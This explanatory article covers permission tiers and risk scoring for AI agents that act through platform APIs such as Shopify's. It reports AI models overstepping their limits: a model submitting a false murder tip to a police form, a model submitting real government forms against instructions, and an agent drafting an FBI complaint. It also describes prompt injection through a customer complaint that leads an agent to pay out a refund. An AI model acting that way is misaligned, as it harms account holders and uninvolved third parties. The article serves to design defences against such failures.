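# Permission tiers for AI agents that act through platform APIs

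## How an AI agent acts through a platform, and the five tiers

Permission tiers are rules that an online platform, such as a shop, a bank or a mail service, uses to decide what an outside AI agent may do on a user's behalf. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by calling tools, and here it comes from someone other than the platform. The account holder is the person or firm whose account the agent uses. The platform sets a condition for each of its actions ("look up order", "issue refund", "send message") rather than admitting or barring the agent as a whole. The same agent might then read orders freely and issue small refunds, but be unable to change the bank account that receives the shop's revenue.

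Platforms already give such agents access. Shopify makes software for running online shops, and its help page *AI-powered tools* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Muse, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot among the outside tools that a merchant can connect to a store to manage its products, orders and customers. Shopifreaks' *Shopify launches ChatGPT and Claude connector apps* (2026) reported the launch of the ChatGPT and Claude apps in May.

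The agent has no rights of its own on the platform. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control this kind of account use, call the agent's authority derivative: the account holder may already do these things by hand, and the open question is whether she may have software do them for her. The right they describe is revocable and leaves her as the principal. It covers only how she uses her account and doesn't extend to anything she could not do herself. Platforms and agent makers dispute whether any such right binds the platform.

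### One refund, from request to reply

Suppose a merchant types to her AI agent, "The customer's mug arrived broken, refund him 20 dollars." The agent could use screen operation, which means reading the screen and tapping or clicking as a person would. Or it could use the platform's API (application programming interface), the set of operations that the platform opens to other software, each with fixed inputs and a fixed form of reply. Some agents can use both. The model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), for example, can click at a point on the screen or call an outside service with structured arguments. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), which measures how much of a program agents can reach, describes screen operation as fragile and error-prone and APIs as more stable.

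Before the agent can use the API, the merchant has to grant it access. On Shopify, she installs an app from inside the AI tool, logs in to her store, and approves a level of access on the install page. The agent's software then receives an access token, a string of characters it sends with each request in place of a password. The token carries scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action the software may request. For example, Shopify's `read_orders` scope lets software view orders, and `write_orders` also lets it change them.

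A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured output that names an operation and fills in its inputs. The software around the model turns the tool call into an API request and sends it with the token. For the broken mug, the agent's first call looks up the order and the customer's complaint.

Reading a customer's complaint exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or other input that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. A customer could easily hide a line in the complaint telling any AI system that reads it to refund the whole order. If the agent obeys, its request looks normal to the platform because the token is genuine and the merchant granted it.

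The software requests the refund in its next call. Shopify's *Create a refund for an item in an order* gives sample requests in which the software identifies the order, lists the items or shipping costs, and can enter the sum in an ordinary amount field. Most of the samples also include a unique key meant to stop an accidental repeat of the request from paying the refund twice.

The platform now checks the token. Shopify's *refundCreate mutation* lists `write_orders` as the scope that the refund call requires. Auth0's *The API Authorization Hierarchy of Needs* explains that, besides checking the merchant's grant, the API must verify that the user still holds the permission she passed on. (Auth0 sells login and authorization software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.) Shopify does something similar for staff accounts. According to Shopify's *Manage access scopes*, the platform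 narrows the app's scopes to what each employee may do, so a call can fail for one employee and succeed for another.

If the scope is missing, the platform rejects the request. LaunchMyStore, another shop platform, returns 403, the standard web status code for "forbidden". Shopify returns the error `ACCESS_DENIED` in a response whose status code indicates success, and warns developers that software will miss the error if it checks only the status code. An agent with this flaw could tell the merchant that it had issued a refund when it hadn't.

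If the check passes, the platform issues the refund and returns its ID, the total and the transaction's status. The agent then summarizes these in a sentence for the merchant. No person does anything after her first instruction.

### Why a yes-or-no grant fits badly

The scope check determines whether the token's bearer may change orders, regardless of the amount. A token that lets the agent refund $20 for a mug also lets it refund $2,000 for a sofa. Shopify limits the order scopes to orders from the last 60 days unless the app holds a further scope. It also caps refunds at what the customer paid, but *Refund Input* includes a field, `allowOverRefunding`, that lets the software making the request ask to exceed the cap. The field is off by default.

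Some calls add a second condition. Shopify's *returnRefund*, an older call for returned goods, requires the user to hold a separate `refund_orders` permission as well as the scope. That permission controls who may issue refunds, but again doesn't limit the amount. GoDaddy's *refundOrder*, which marks an order as refunded, lists four general order scopes and none specific to refunds.

Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that issues small goodwill refunds but holds `billing:write` because the billing system offers no narrower scope. When a user tells it to refund order 12345 in full, the agent pays out 10,000 dollars, leaving a record identical to that of any legitimate refund. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction if the scope is broad and the agent does what a user tells it.

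A cautious merchant could grant read-only access instead. That would stop the 10,000-dollar refund, but it would also stop the 20-dollar refund, the price change, the reply to the customer and most of the other work she wanted an agent to do. Shopify also warns merchants that after approving an AI tool's access, they cannot reduce it without uninstalling the app.

Finer scopes would help up to a point. Auth0 gives the example of a permission named `billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd`, but advises against writing limits into scopes this way because every combination of action and amount would need its own label. It prefers that the system check each request, including the amount, against a stored rule. A platform that does this can give responses other than yes or no.

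### The five tiers

The five-tier scheme classifies things that platforms already do separately. It has no identifiable inventor, and no published standard appears to set it out in this form. Meow, a finance platform for businesses, advertises a similar scheme with three tiers for AI agents: read-only, request-to-spend with human approval, and full autonomy for customers who opt in. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels, but they grade whole agents by technical capability. Zhang and Xu come closer to the five-tier scheme by arguing that permission should be granted task by task, so that permission to summarize messages does not include permission to send them.

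Under direct execution, the platform carries out the agent's request at once, with no human step. Only the API's ordinary limits apply, such as the scope check and a cap on requests per minute. Looking up an order in the shop belongs to this tier.

Under limited execution, the platform also acts at once, but only within set caps on amount, number, time or recipient. With a cap of 50 dollars per refund, the 20-dollar refund for the mug goes through. In Auth0's example, which has the same cap, the system rejects a request for 75 dollars. The platform may only refuse the request, or it may also offer the agent another route, such as asking a person to approve the larger sum.

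Draft-only submission lets the agent prepare an action but not carry it out. The agent writes a reply to the unhappy customer, and the platform stores it until a person opens the draft and sends it. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* describes a similar default on the buyer's side, where the agent prepares a checkout for the user.

With platform-confirmed execution, the agent requests a real action, such as a payment to the shop's supplier, and the platform holds the request until it passes the platform's own confirmation step, normally a prompt to the account holder. The prompt can specify the exact action. In Auth0's example, the user is asked to approve a refund of 2,000 dollars to a named customer for a numbered order.

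No agent access means that the platform allows only people to take the action. Changing the payout bank account is a natural candidate, because whoever controls that setting receives all later income. Shopify's scope list already comes close to this. It has a scope for reading the bank accounts used for payouts but none for changing them, and this applies to all apps, not only agents.

These placements are illustrations. Another shop might let its agent send routine replies directly, or demand confirmation for every refund, depending on how reversible the action is, how much money it moves and how often the agent performs it. What stays fixed for each tier is the division of labour:

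| Tier | Action in the shop | Who starts it | Who finishes it | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | Look up an order | The agent | The platform, at once | The order's data |
| Limited execution | Refund 20 dollars | The agent | The platform, at once, if the request is within the caps | The refund's ID and amount, or a refusal |
| Draft-only submission | Write a reply to a customer | The agent, by preparing a draft | A person, by opening the draft and sending it | The draft's ID |
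| Platform-confirmed execution | Pay a supplier | The agent | The platform, after the account holder confirms | A "pending" notice, later the outcome |
| No agent access | Change the payout bank account | A person | The platform, at that person's request | A refusal, if it tries |

### A draft and a pending request

Draft-only submission and platform-confirmed execution are easy to confuse because both require a person to act before anything takes effect. They differ in what the platform stores while it waits for that person.

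An agent's draft reply to a customer is text saved in a folder with no instruction to send it, and it can stay there indefinitely. The merchant may rewrite much of it before sending it. She sends it under her own permissions, so she can do so even if she has since revoked the agent's access.

A pending payment is a complete instruction, with payee and amount filled in, and it runs as soon as the merchant confirms it. She can only approve or decline. If she thinks the supplier should get 900 dollars instead of 1,000, she has to decline, and the agent has to submit a new request. Pending requests also tend to lapse. In Auth0's design, the requested action doesn't run if the user lets the prompt time out.

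The agent learns when the supplier's payment has gone through and can then continue, for instance by marking the invoice as paid. But after it submits a draft, its part is over unless the platform lets it check later what happened to the text.

Product design can erase the distinction between drafts and confirmations. A merchant is supposed to open a draft before releasing it, whereas a confirmation may take one tap. Auth0 observes that people who face approval prompts often end up clicking yes to everything. A "send all" button under twenty unopened drafts works as a confirmation prompt that shows the merchant less information. If the agent's own token can also send the draft, it is direct execution in two steps, even if the platform labels it a draft.

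### Platform-side and agent-side permission

The platform enforces all five tiers on its own servers, whereas the permission prompts familiar from AI assistants run in the agent's software. Fourthwall, another shop platform, tells its users that its app for ChatGPT and Claude acts only after they confirm in the chat. That confirmation happens in the assistant's window, so its reliability depends on the software that displays it, although to the merchant it looks much like platform-confirmed execution.

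Agent-side permission checks vary in strength. In a weak check, the user sees a confirmation request only if the model outputs one. The Qwen model has an `ask_user` action for confirming payments and other consequential operations, but it selects this action from the same list as `api_call`, so a model that misjudges the situation or has been misled by a prompt injection can output the call without asking first. A stronger check runs in the program around the model, where the model's output cannot skip it. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for grading how well an operator controls its agents, requires mechanisms that enforce the rules, not just prompts that the agent may ignore.

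Even the stronger version protects only those who use that program. A shop's API receives requests from many agents, some of them written by amateurs, and the platform cannot inspect the software behind each one. Auth0 therefore wants the system that executes an operation to enforce its own rules regardless of the agent's own checks, so that the rules still apply if an attacker takes over the agent's software.

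Shopify enforces an AI tool's scopes but currently leaves any further confirmation to the toolmaker. Its help page tells merchants to find out, before they finish connecting a tool, whether it will prompt them before making a change. The page adds that Shopify does not review or approve the tool's actions and that the merchant is responsible for mistakes.

A written prohibition does not block requests by itself. PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* reported on a notice in the code of Shopify storefronts that forbids automated purchases without a final review step. A Shopify engineer described the addition as a comment for curious humans.

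The platform can't check whether a request matches what the merchant intended. Suppose an agent requests a 20-dollar refund for the wrong customer. If the amount is within the cap and the token is valid, the server will process the refund, because it has no access to the conversation in which the merchant named a different customer. The agent's software does have that conversation and could catch the error, which is a good reason to keep its prompts even where the platform has tiers. The tiers also apply only to requests that the platform can recognize as an agent's. An agent that operates the screen in the merchant's logged-in browser sends the same clicks she would, and the platform will treat the agent as the account holder unless it can tell them apart.

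## Measuring reversibility, monetary impact and frequency

A platform assigns actions as different as refunds, price changes and file deletions to tiers by comparing them on three criteria. Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects of an action. Monetary impact is how much money one execution can move, commit or lose. Frequency is how often an agent performs the action in a given period. Some of these values are in the request itself. The platform has to estimate others from its own records, and a few depend on events it never observes.

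### Reversibility

Being able to restore a record is too weak a test of reversibility here, though developers often use it, because restoring the record may not undo the effects of the change. Suppose an agent lists a 20-dollar mug at 2 dollars. Another call restores the old price within a second, but if forty customers have already bought the mug, the merchant must either ship forty mugs at a loss or cancel the orders and explain herself.

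The value should therefore describe what share of an action's real-world effects someone can reverse, how long they have to do so, and who pays for it.

Moving a file to a recycle bin is easy to reverse. The owner can restore the whole file with a click until the bin empties, often after about 30 days. After that, recovery depends on whether anyone kept a backup.

A buyer can dispute a card payment through her bank, often for weeks or months afterwards. If the dispute succeeds, she gets the whole sum back through a chargeback. The money comes from the seller, who may have already shipped the goods and usually also owes a fee. A platform that stores only "reversible: yes" therefore records that the buyer can recover her money but omits the seller's loss.

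A settled bank transfer is harder to undo. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but it often needs the recipient's agreement, and a fraudster will have emptied the account. The sender can recover anything from all of the money to none of it, and the recoverable share tends to fall by the hour. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, notes that cryptocurrency offers fewer ways to reverse a payment, and that an agent with a transfer tool can cause immediate and irreversible losses.

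Sending a message is irreversible once someone has read it. The sender can sometimes delete the recipient's copy, but the recipient still knows what it said. Sending a correction is a new action with its own effects.

The time window only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. If a share *s* of the loss is recoverable within the window, and the chance of noticing in time is *q*, the average share recovered is *q* × *s*. For example, if a merchant could recover 90 percent of a mistaken 1,000-dollar payment within two weeks, and she checks her accounts often enough to catch half of such mistakes in that time, she recovers 45 percent on average. Her average loss is 550 dollars, plus the cost of recovering the money. The same payment is more reversible for a firm that reconciles its accounts daily.

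Reversibility also depends on the current state of what the agent is acting on. A merchant can easily cancel an order before the warehouse ships it, but after that the merchant has to arrange a return. A fixed reversibility label for "cancel order" or "place order" will be wrong for part of the order's life, so the platform does better to check the order's state when the request arrives.

Most platforms already have data they can use to estimate these values. Their logs record how many file restorations and payment recalls people attempted, how many succeeded, how long after the original action they came, and the fees and staff time they required. However, these logs make the platform look better than it is because they include only the mistakes that someone reported. They also don't cover what happens outside the platform. For example, a mail service can record that it withdrew a message,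 but it may have no record of whether the recipient had already read it in a preview.

A platform can also change how reversible an action is by design. If it holds each outgoing email for a minute, the email is fully reversible for that minute.

By this measure, the 20-dollar refund for the broken mug is close to irreversible. Once the money has reached the customer's card, the merchant generally can't pull it back and would have to ask the customer to pay again. But hardly anyone would worry about such a small sum, so the scheme also needs the second criterion, monetary impact.

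### Monetary impact

A refund request includes the amount to be refunded, but many other actions cost money without a specified amount. Even when a request includes an amount, the amount at risk can be very different. The hypothetical cases below separate the amount that moves immediately, the amount the account holder is then committed to, and the amount she could lose if the action was a mistake and nothing was recovered.

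| Action | Moved at once | Committed | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 20 dollars to the wrong customer | 20 dollars | Nothing further | 20 dollars |
| Start a subscription at 15 dollars a month with a 12-month minimum term | 15 dollars | 180 dollars in all | 180 dollars |
| Set an advertising budget of 50 dollars a day with no end date | Nothing | 50 dollars a day until someone stops it | 1,050 dollars after three weeks |
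| Move 10,000 dollars between two of the merchant's own accounts | 10,000 dollars | Nothing further | Close to nothing |
| List an 800-dollar sofa at 80 dollars | Nothing | Nothing until customers order | 720 dollars for each sofa sold |

The amount moved is the easiest measure to collect but the worst guide to which actions to stop. A platform that relied on the amount alone would stop the transfer between the merchant's own accounts and allow the sofa transaction.

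The platform calculates the amount committed from the price, the minimum term and the renewal rule. An open-ended commitment has no fixed total, so the platform has to choose a period over which to add up the charges. A sensible period is the time the account holder would probably take to notice the charges, such as a billing cycle. If she sees her advertising costs once a month, a budget of 50 dollars a day in effect commits her to about 1,500 dollars.

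The possible loss has to be estimated, but the platform can often calculate a maximum from data it holds. If the shop has twelve sofas in stock and the software rejects orders beyond that number, the wrong price can cost at most 12 × $720, or $8,640. A half-price discount code with unlimited uses has no maximum loss. The platform can create one by requiring a limit on uses, which gives the action a value to compare.

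Monetary impact can be stated in dollars or relative to the size of the account. A loss of 500 dollars may be negligible to a furniture chain but a month's profit to someone who sells mugs from her kitchen, so a single dollar figure for all accounts will be too strict for the chain and too loose for the mug seller. The possible loss in the table is the loss before recovery, because a platform that subtracts recoverable money from monetary impact and then also scores reversibility counts the same recovery twice. The rule that assigns the tier determines how to combine monetary impact and reversibility.

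### Frequency

A platform can measure frequency directly because it logs every request, but it has to decide which requests to add together. It needs a count for each account as well as for each agent. If two agents connected to one store each issue thirty refunds a day, the merchant has paid out sixty times, even though neither agent's count is unusually high. A rolling 24-hour count prevents an agent from using up one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after, which a calendar-day count would allow. A newly connected agent has no history, so the platform has to start from an expected rate, for example the number of refunds the store's staff issued by hand in the previous month.

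Losses from small errors grow with the number of calls. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's 20-dollar refunds go to customers who weren't owed them. This costs the merchant an average of 2 dollars a week at 10 refunds a week, and 400 dollars at 2,000. Rare accidents also become likely over many calls. If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one of 1,000 calls does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

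This arithmetic optimistically assumes that errors are independent. An agent that has misread the store's returns policy will misapply it to every customer who asks that day. Errors can also be correlated across accounts. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it. A fault that disrupts one merchant for an afternoon could produce the same wrong refund in thousands of stores across the platform at once.

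But high frequency also makes human review more time-consuming. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a refund, checking 10 refunds a week takes five minutes and checking 2,000 takes almost 17 hours. As an agent acts more often, there is more for a reviewer to catch, but human review becomes less practical.

At a wage of 24 dollars an hour, a 30-second check of a refund costs 20 cents. With an error rate of 1 percent and 20 dollars at stake, the check saves 20 cents on average if the reviewer catches every mistake, so the merchant breaks even at best. For a 2,000-dollar payment to a supplier, the same check at the same error rate saves 20 dollars on average. The number of refunds doesn't affect this comparison, because errors and labour both grow in proportion to it.

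Frequency still matters, for reasons the simple sum leaves out. The merchant has a fixed number of hours, and her attention drops as requests pile up, so the two-thousandth check is probably worse than the tenth. Checking one refund in twenty would take her 50 minutes a week. Because errors come in runs, she would probably spot a misread returns policy soon, though she would miss most one-off mistakes. Such sampling makes little sense at ten refunds a week.

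### What agents are asked to do

A platform could take its first estimates from two large 2026 studies of what agents do across many services, although neither study measures all three criteria.

Stein counted tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. An MCP server is a small program that bundles one or more tools, such as the functions of a mail service. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates and unrelated code left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted each tool into one of three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance.

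Action tools made up 36 percent of available tools. Their share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the sixteen months. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The 65 percent is based on downloads, which record installations rather than calls, so it doesn't show how much of agents' work changes something. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A merchant who installs a mail server to have her inbox summarized thus adds one use of "send" and one of "delete", even if her agent never uses either. The figures also leave out ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The 65 percent is therefore much less certain than the trend towards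 tools that act, which is convincing because it also appears among servers from registered companies, where the share rose from 21 to 71 percent.

Fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools by hand and agreed with the model's sorting in 81 percent of cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The payment labels are less reliable. Six people agreed with the model in 83 percent of cases, but kappa was only 0.42. No one labelled the tools for reversibility, which Stein lists as future work.

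Stein tried to measure how much is at stake by matching tools to occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes a survey in which workers rate how far their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools matched occupations in the middle of that scale, but high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the general pattern would predict. This method rates the whole job rather than each action. Medical tools, for example, process images and do not authorize prescriptions. A bank that rated its API this way would give "download statement" and "send payment" the same score.

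Much of the growth in action tools came from general-purpose ones that operate a browser or a whole computer. The reversibility, monetary impact and frequency of their actions are hard to measure. A call named "issue refund" has a known purpose and an amount field, whereas a call named "click" may open a menu or make a purchase. Stein draws a similar contrast between a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose risks are clear, and a browser tool, which can fetch a needed file or malware. A platform that wants to score actions therefore has a reason to steer agents from its user interface to its API.

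Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from traffic on Anthropic's public API, through which other firms build software on Claude. Claude classified each call from its context, including the conversation up to that point. About 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

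The 0.8 percent figure is the only direct measurement of irreversible actions in either study, but a low rate per call is compatible with a high rate per job. An agent that reads forty messages and then sends one reply makes only one irreversible call in forty-one, yet every one of its jobs includes an irreversible action. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently across calls, a run of 100 calls would include at least one about 55 percent of the time. They surely aren't, since some agents send mail all day and others never do. As Anthropic acknowledges, sampling single calls also gives long jobs more weight than jobs that finish in a few steps. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and a coding agent may edit the same files hundreds of times in one job.

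Claude's labels may be wrong, because it was given only the conversation and the call, not a record of what happened afterwards. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades in the sample went through, and it believes that many of the most alarming calls were tests. Privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting customers' data by hand, so they validated the labels on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was involved. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds.

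In the study, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that the share may be lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

A shop or bank should expect a different mix of actions from those in either study. Its API has no source code to edit, and a larger proportion of its actions move money or reach other people. The share of irreversible actions is probably well above 0.8 percent, but the platform can measure this only by classifying its own actions and counting its own calls.

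### Serious harm with no money in it

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its own models. The report's four categories of unintended action include submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had prohibited the model from signing in, opening an account, giving out personal details, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who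 matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarizes two cases from the same report that involve government forms. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A platform can prevent this second mistake on its API because it can identify which call is final, while an agent on a website has to infer this from how the page looks.

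Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and the police account of the murder tip supports that judgment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the department found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. But that outcome depended on a spam filter. If the tip had passed the filter, detectives might have spent days on an invented witness, and suspicion might have fallen on someone who happened to live on that street.

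The tip scores low on all three criteria because it neither moved nor committed money, it happened once, and someone could have deleted the record in a moment. It also passed the rules Anthropic had given the model, which were a rough version of the same test because they excluded purchases and destruction.

A defender of the three criteria could reply that the problem is a careless reading of reversibility. The criterion should cover effects in the world, and a false tip that reaches detectives is hard to undo, so the action scores badly after all. Late detection makes the score worse. The police say that Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, so a 30-day window for corrections would have closed long before.

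This reply is only partly right, because reversibility measures whether someone can undo an effect, not how bad the effect is. A careful measure of reversibility would have marked the tip as hard to undo, but it would have marked a thank-you note to a customer the same way, since nobody can unsend that either. Of the three criteria, only monetary impact measures the size of a harm, and it counts anything without a price as zero.

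The sum involved can even be misleading. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* describes an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent ran a small vending business in the company's offices. After deciding to close the business, the agent noticed that it was still being charged a $2 fee and wrote an email reporting this to the FBI as a cyber financial crime. The email was never sent because the team checked all outgoing communication, whereas a spending cap would not have stopped it.

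Harms of this kind fall into at least three groups. The first is harm to third parties, who never agreed to the agent's access. The account holder can accept the risk of losing her own money, but she cannot consent for a stranger whom the police might question.

Legal effect is another. Stein found MCP servers for filing taxes and generating legal documents, and a wrong entry in a tax return can matter far more than the filing fee. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the act. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania law makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give the police a false report. Software may not count as a person, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone running the test knew of the tip when the model sent it.

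Disclosure of private data is the hardest harm to catch with the three criteria, because a lookup can expose data without moving money or changing any record. Frequency can reveal someone copying a whole customer list, for example through fifty thousand order lookups in an hour, but disclosing a single medical file can also do harm. In its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while calls that traded cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 2.2, the reverse of the order a platform would get by ranking them on monetary impact.

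Such a score is one way to fill the gap. It can reflect considerations that nobody listed in advance, but the company itself regards the numbers as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. They would also be hard to explain to an account holder whose agent the platform had just refused. The platform could instead put a price on the harm, as courts do when they award damages, but it would need that price before the harm occurs, for people it knows nothing about.

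A simpler method is to add yes-or-no flags to the three values. The flags record whether the action affects anyone besides the account holder, whether it makes a statement or accepts an obligation with legal force, and whether it gives private data to someone who did not have it. Most API actions have a fixed purpose, so the platform's staff can set the flags once, when they design the action. The flags should be able to raise an action's tier even when its monetary impact is zero.

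Actions that send free text are still hard to classify. "Send message" can carry a delivery date, an accusation or a customer's home address, and the action looks the same in each case. The platform can scan the text, though such filters make errors, or judge by the recipient. An agent's reply to a customer about their own order rarely needs a flag, but a message to a police force, a court, a tax office or the whole customer list should always have one.

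## Placing an action in a tier

A platform that has values for reversibility, monetary impact and frequency still has to turn them into a tier. One way to combine them is to estimate how much money the account holder will lose to an action's mistakes in an average month:

expected monthly loss = *n* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

Here *n* is the number of calls a month (frequency), *p* is the share of calls that are wrong, *L* is the loss from one wrong call before any recovery (monetary impact), and *r* is the share of that loss the account holder recovers on average (reversibility). The error rate *p* depends on both the agent and the action, and it is the hardest of the four to know in advance.

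### Equal losses, different tiers

A merchant's expected loss is the same in two hypothetical cases. In the first, an agent issues 500 refunds a month of 40 dollars each and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and the merchant recovers half of the money lost. Her expected loss is 500 × 0.01 × 40 × 0.5, or 100 dollars a month. In the second, the agent makes 2 transfers a month of 5,000 dollars each to suppliers, again with 1 percent errors, and she recovers nothing. Her expected loss is 2 × 0.01 × 5,000 × 1, which is also 100 dollars a month.

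The refunds and the transfers lose the same amount on average, but the refund losses are much more predictable from month to month. About five refunds go wrong in a typical month, at a net cost of 20 dollars each, so she almost always loses between 20 and 180 dollars a month and can budget for it. With the transfers, she loses nothing in about 98 months out of 100 and 5,000 dollars in nearly all the others. Over a year of 24 transfers, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 21 percent.

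If she takes 30 seconds to confirm each request, she spends 4 hours and 10 minutes a month on the refunds and one minute on the transfers. At 24 dollars an hour, confirming the refunds costs 100 dollars and confirming the transfers costs 40 cents, and each saves at most 100 dollars. Confirming the refunds therefore breaks even only if she catches every mistake, which is unlikely at that volume. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide to authorizing agents inside organizations, warns that frequent checkpoints can become routine approvals when there are too many actions to review carefully.

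These results use a guessed error rate, but the result for the transfers hardly depends on it. A 20-cent check that catches every mistake pays for itself if the agent gets more than one transfer in 25,000 wrong. The break-even error rate for the refunds is one in 100, so a small change in the agent's accuracy could reverse the result.

The refunds suit limited execution. Suppose the platform caps them at 50 dollars each and 1,000 dollars a day. The caps don't reduce the ordinary loss of 100 dollars a month, but they limit the damage on a day when the 1 percent assumption fails, for instance because a prompt injection has taken over the agent. A cap on the amount is much less useful for the transfers, because one high enough to allow a correct payment of 5,000 dollars also allows a wrong one. The merchant needs only a minute to tell a correct payment from a wrong one, so the transfers suit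 platform-confirmed execution.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, propose a similar calculation for a whole workflow. They add up the labour saved, the errors avoided and the extra revenue, then subtract computing and tool costs, the cost of oversight and the expected loss from wrong changes. They label the formula a hypothesis. Keeping oversight and expected loss as separate terms is useful because a stricter tier usually lowers the expected loss by adding oversight, which costs more.

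### Averaging the criteria or taking the worst

The formula only covers harm with a price. A platform that also wants to compare actions such as deletions and messages could rate each action on each criterion, for example from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe), and then combine the ratings. Under a weighted score, it averages them, perhaps counting some criteria more heavily than others. Under a worst-criterion rule, the highest rating sets the tier. These invented ratings, with equal weights, show how each method goes wrong:

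| Action | Irreversibility | Monetary impact | Frequency | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer list for good | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Issue 500 small refunds a month | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Send a customer a thank-you note | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 4 |

Averaging the criteria places the deletion below the refunds and only just above the thank-you note, because a merchant rarely deletes her customer list and the low frequency offsets the permanent loss. Using only the worst criterion places the deletion high enough, but it puts the thank-you note in the same tier.

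Ali and colleagues reject averaging for anything essential to safety. They think an agent-building platform should pass a set of yes-or-no gates before anyone scores it, because "no capability score should compensate for a failed authorisation control". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence about an agent on four aspects and uses the lowest grade as the overall grade. Neither paper applies its rule to single API actions, but there too a good value should not cancel a dangerous one.

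If actions are placed by weighted score, the choice of weights would decide many cases, because an action can rate high on one criterion and low on another, as the thank-you note shows. Ali and colleagues had a bank's panel rate ten agent platforms on nine dimensions, and the platforms stayed in the same three groups under two other sets of weights. But the ratings on eight of the nine dimensions rose and fell almost exactly with the total, so changing the weights could make little difference. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which panellists who liked a demonstration marked everything high. Staff who rate actions by general impression could produce the same effect, which is a reason to take the values from prices, stock levels and recovery records where possible.

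The worst-criterion rule needs two changes. First, the platform should combine reversibility with the size of the harm before comparing criteria, because irreversibility matters only in proportion to the harm that can't be undone. Second, high frequency is a better reason to cap the total than to require a person's approval each time, because approval works worst when requests are frequent. The worst kind of harm can still set the tier, so that a low monetary loss doesn't offset a leak of private data.

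### A decision procedure

The procedure below is one way to apply these repairs. The platform first sets two limits for each account. The per-call limit is the loss the account holder would accept from one mistake, and the daily limit caps the agent's total for the day. For each request, the platform then works through these questions in order and stops at the first yes.

1. Could the call give someone else control of the account or its income, or loosen the limits on the agent? If so, the tier is no agent access.
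2. Would the call send free text or file a document outside the account? If so, the tier is draft-only submission.
3. Could one wrong call cost more than the per-call limit, harm an outsider, create a legal obligation or give private data to someone who did not have it? If so, the tier is platform-confirmed execution.
4. Could the call cost anything at all, or have an effect that another call could not fully reverse? If so, the tier is limited execution, and the platform asks for confirmation once the day's total reaches the daily limit.
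5. If every answer is no, the tier is direct execution.

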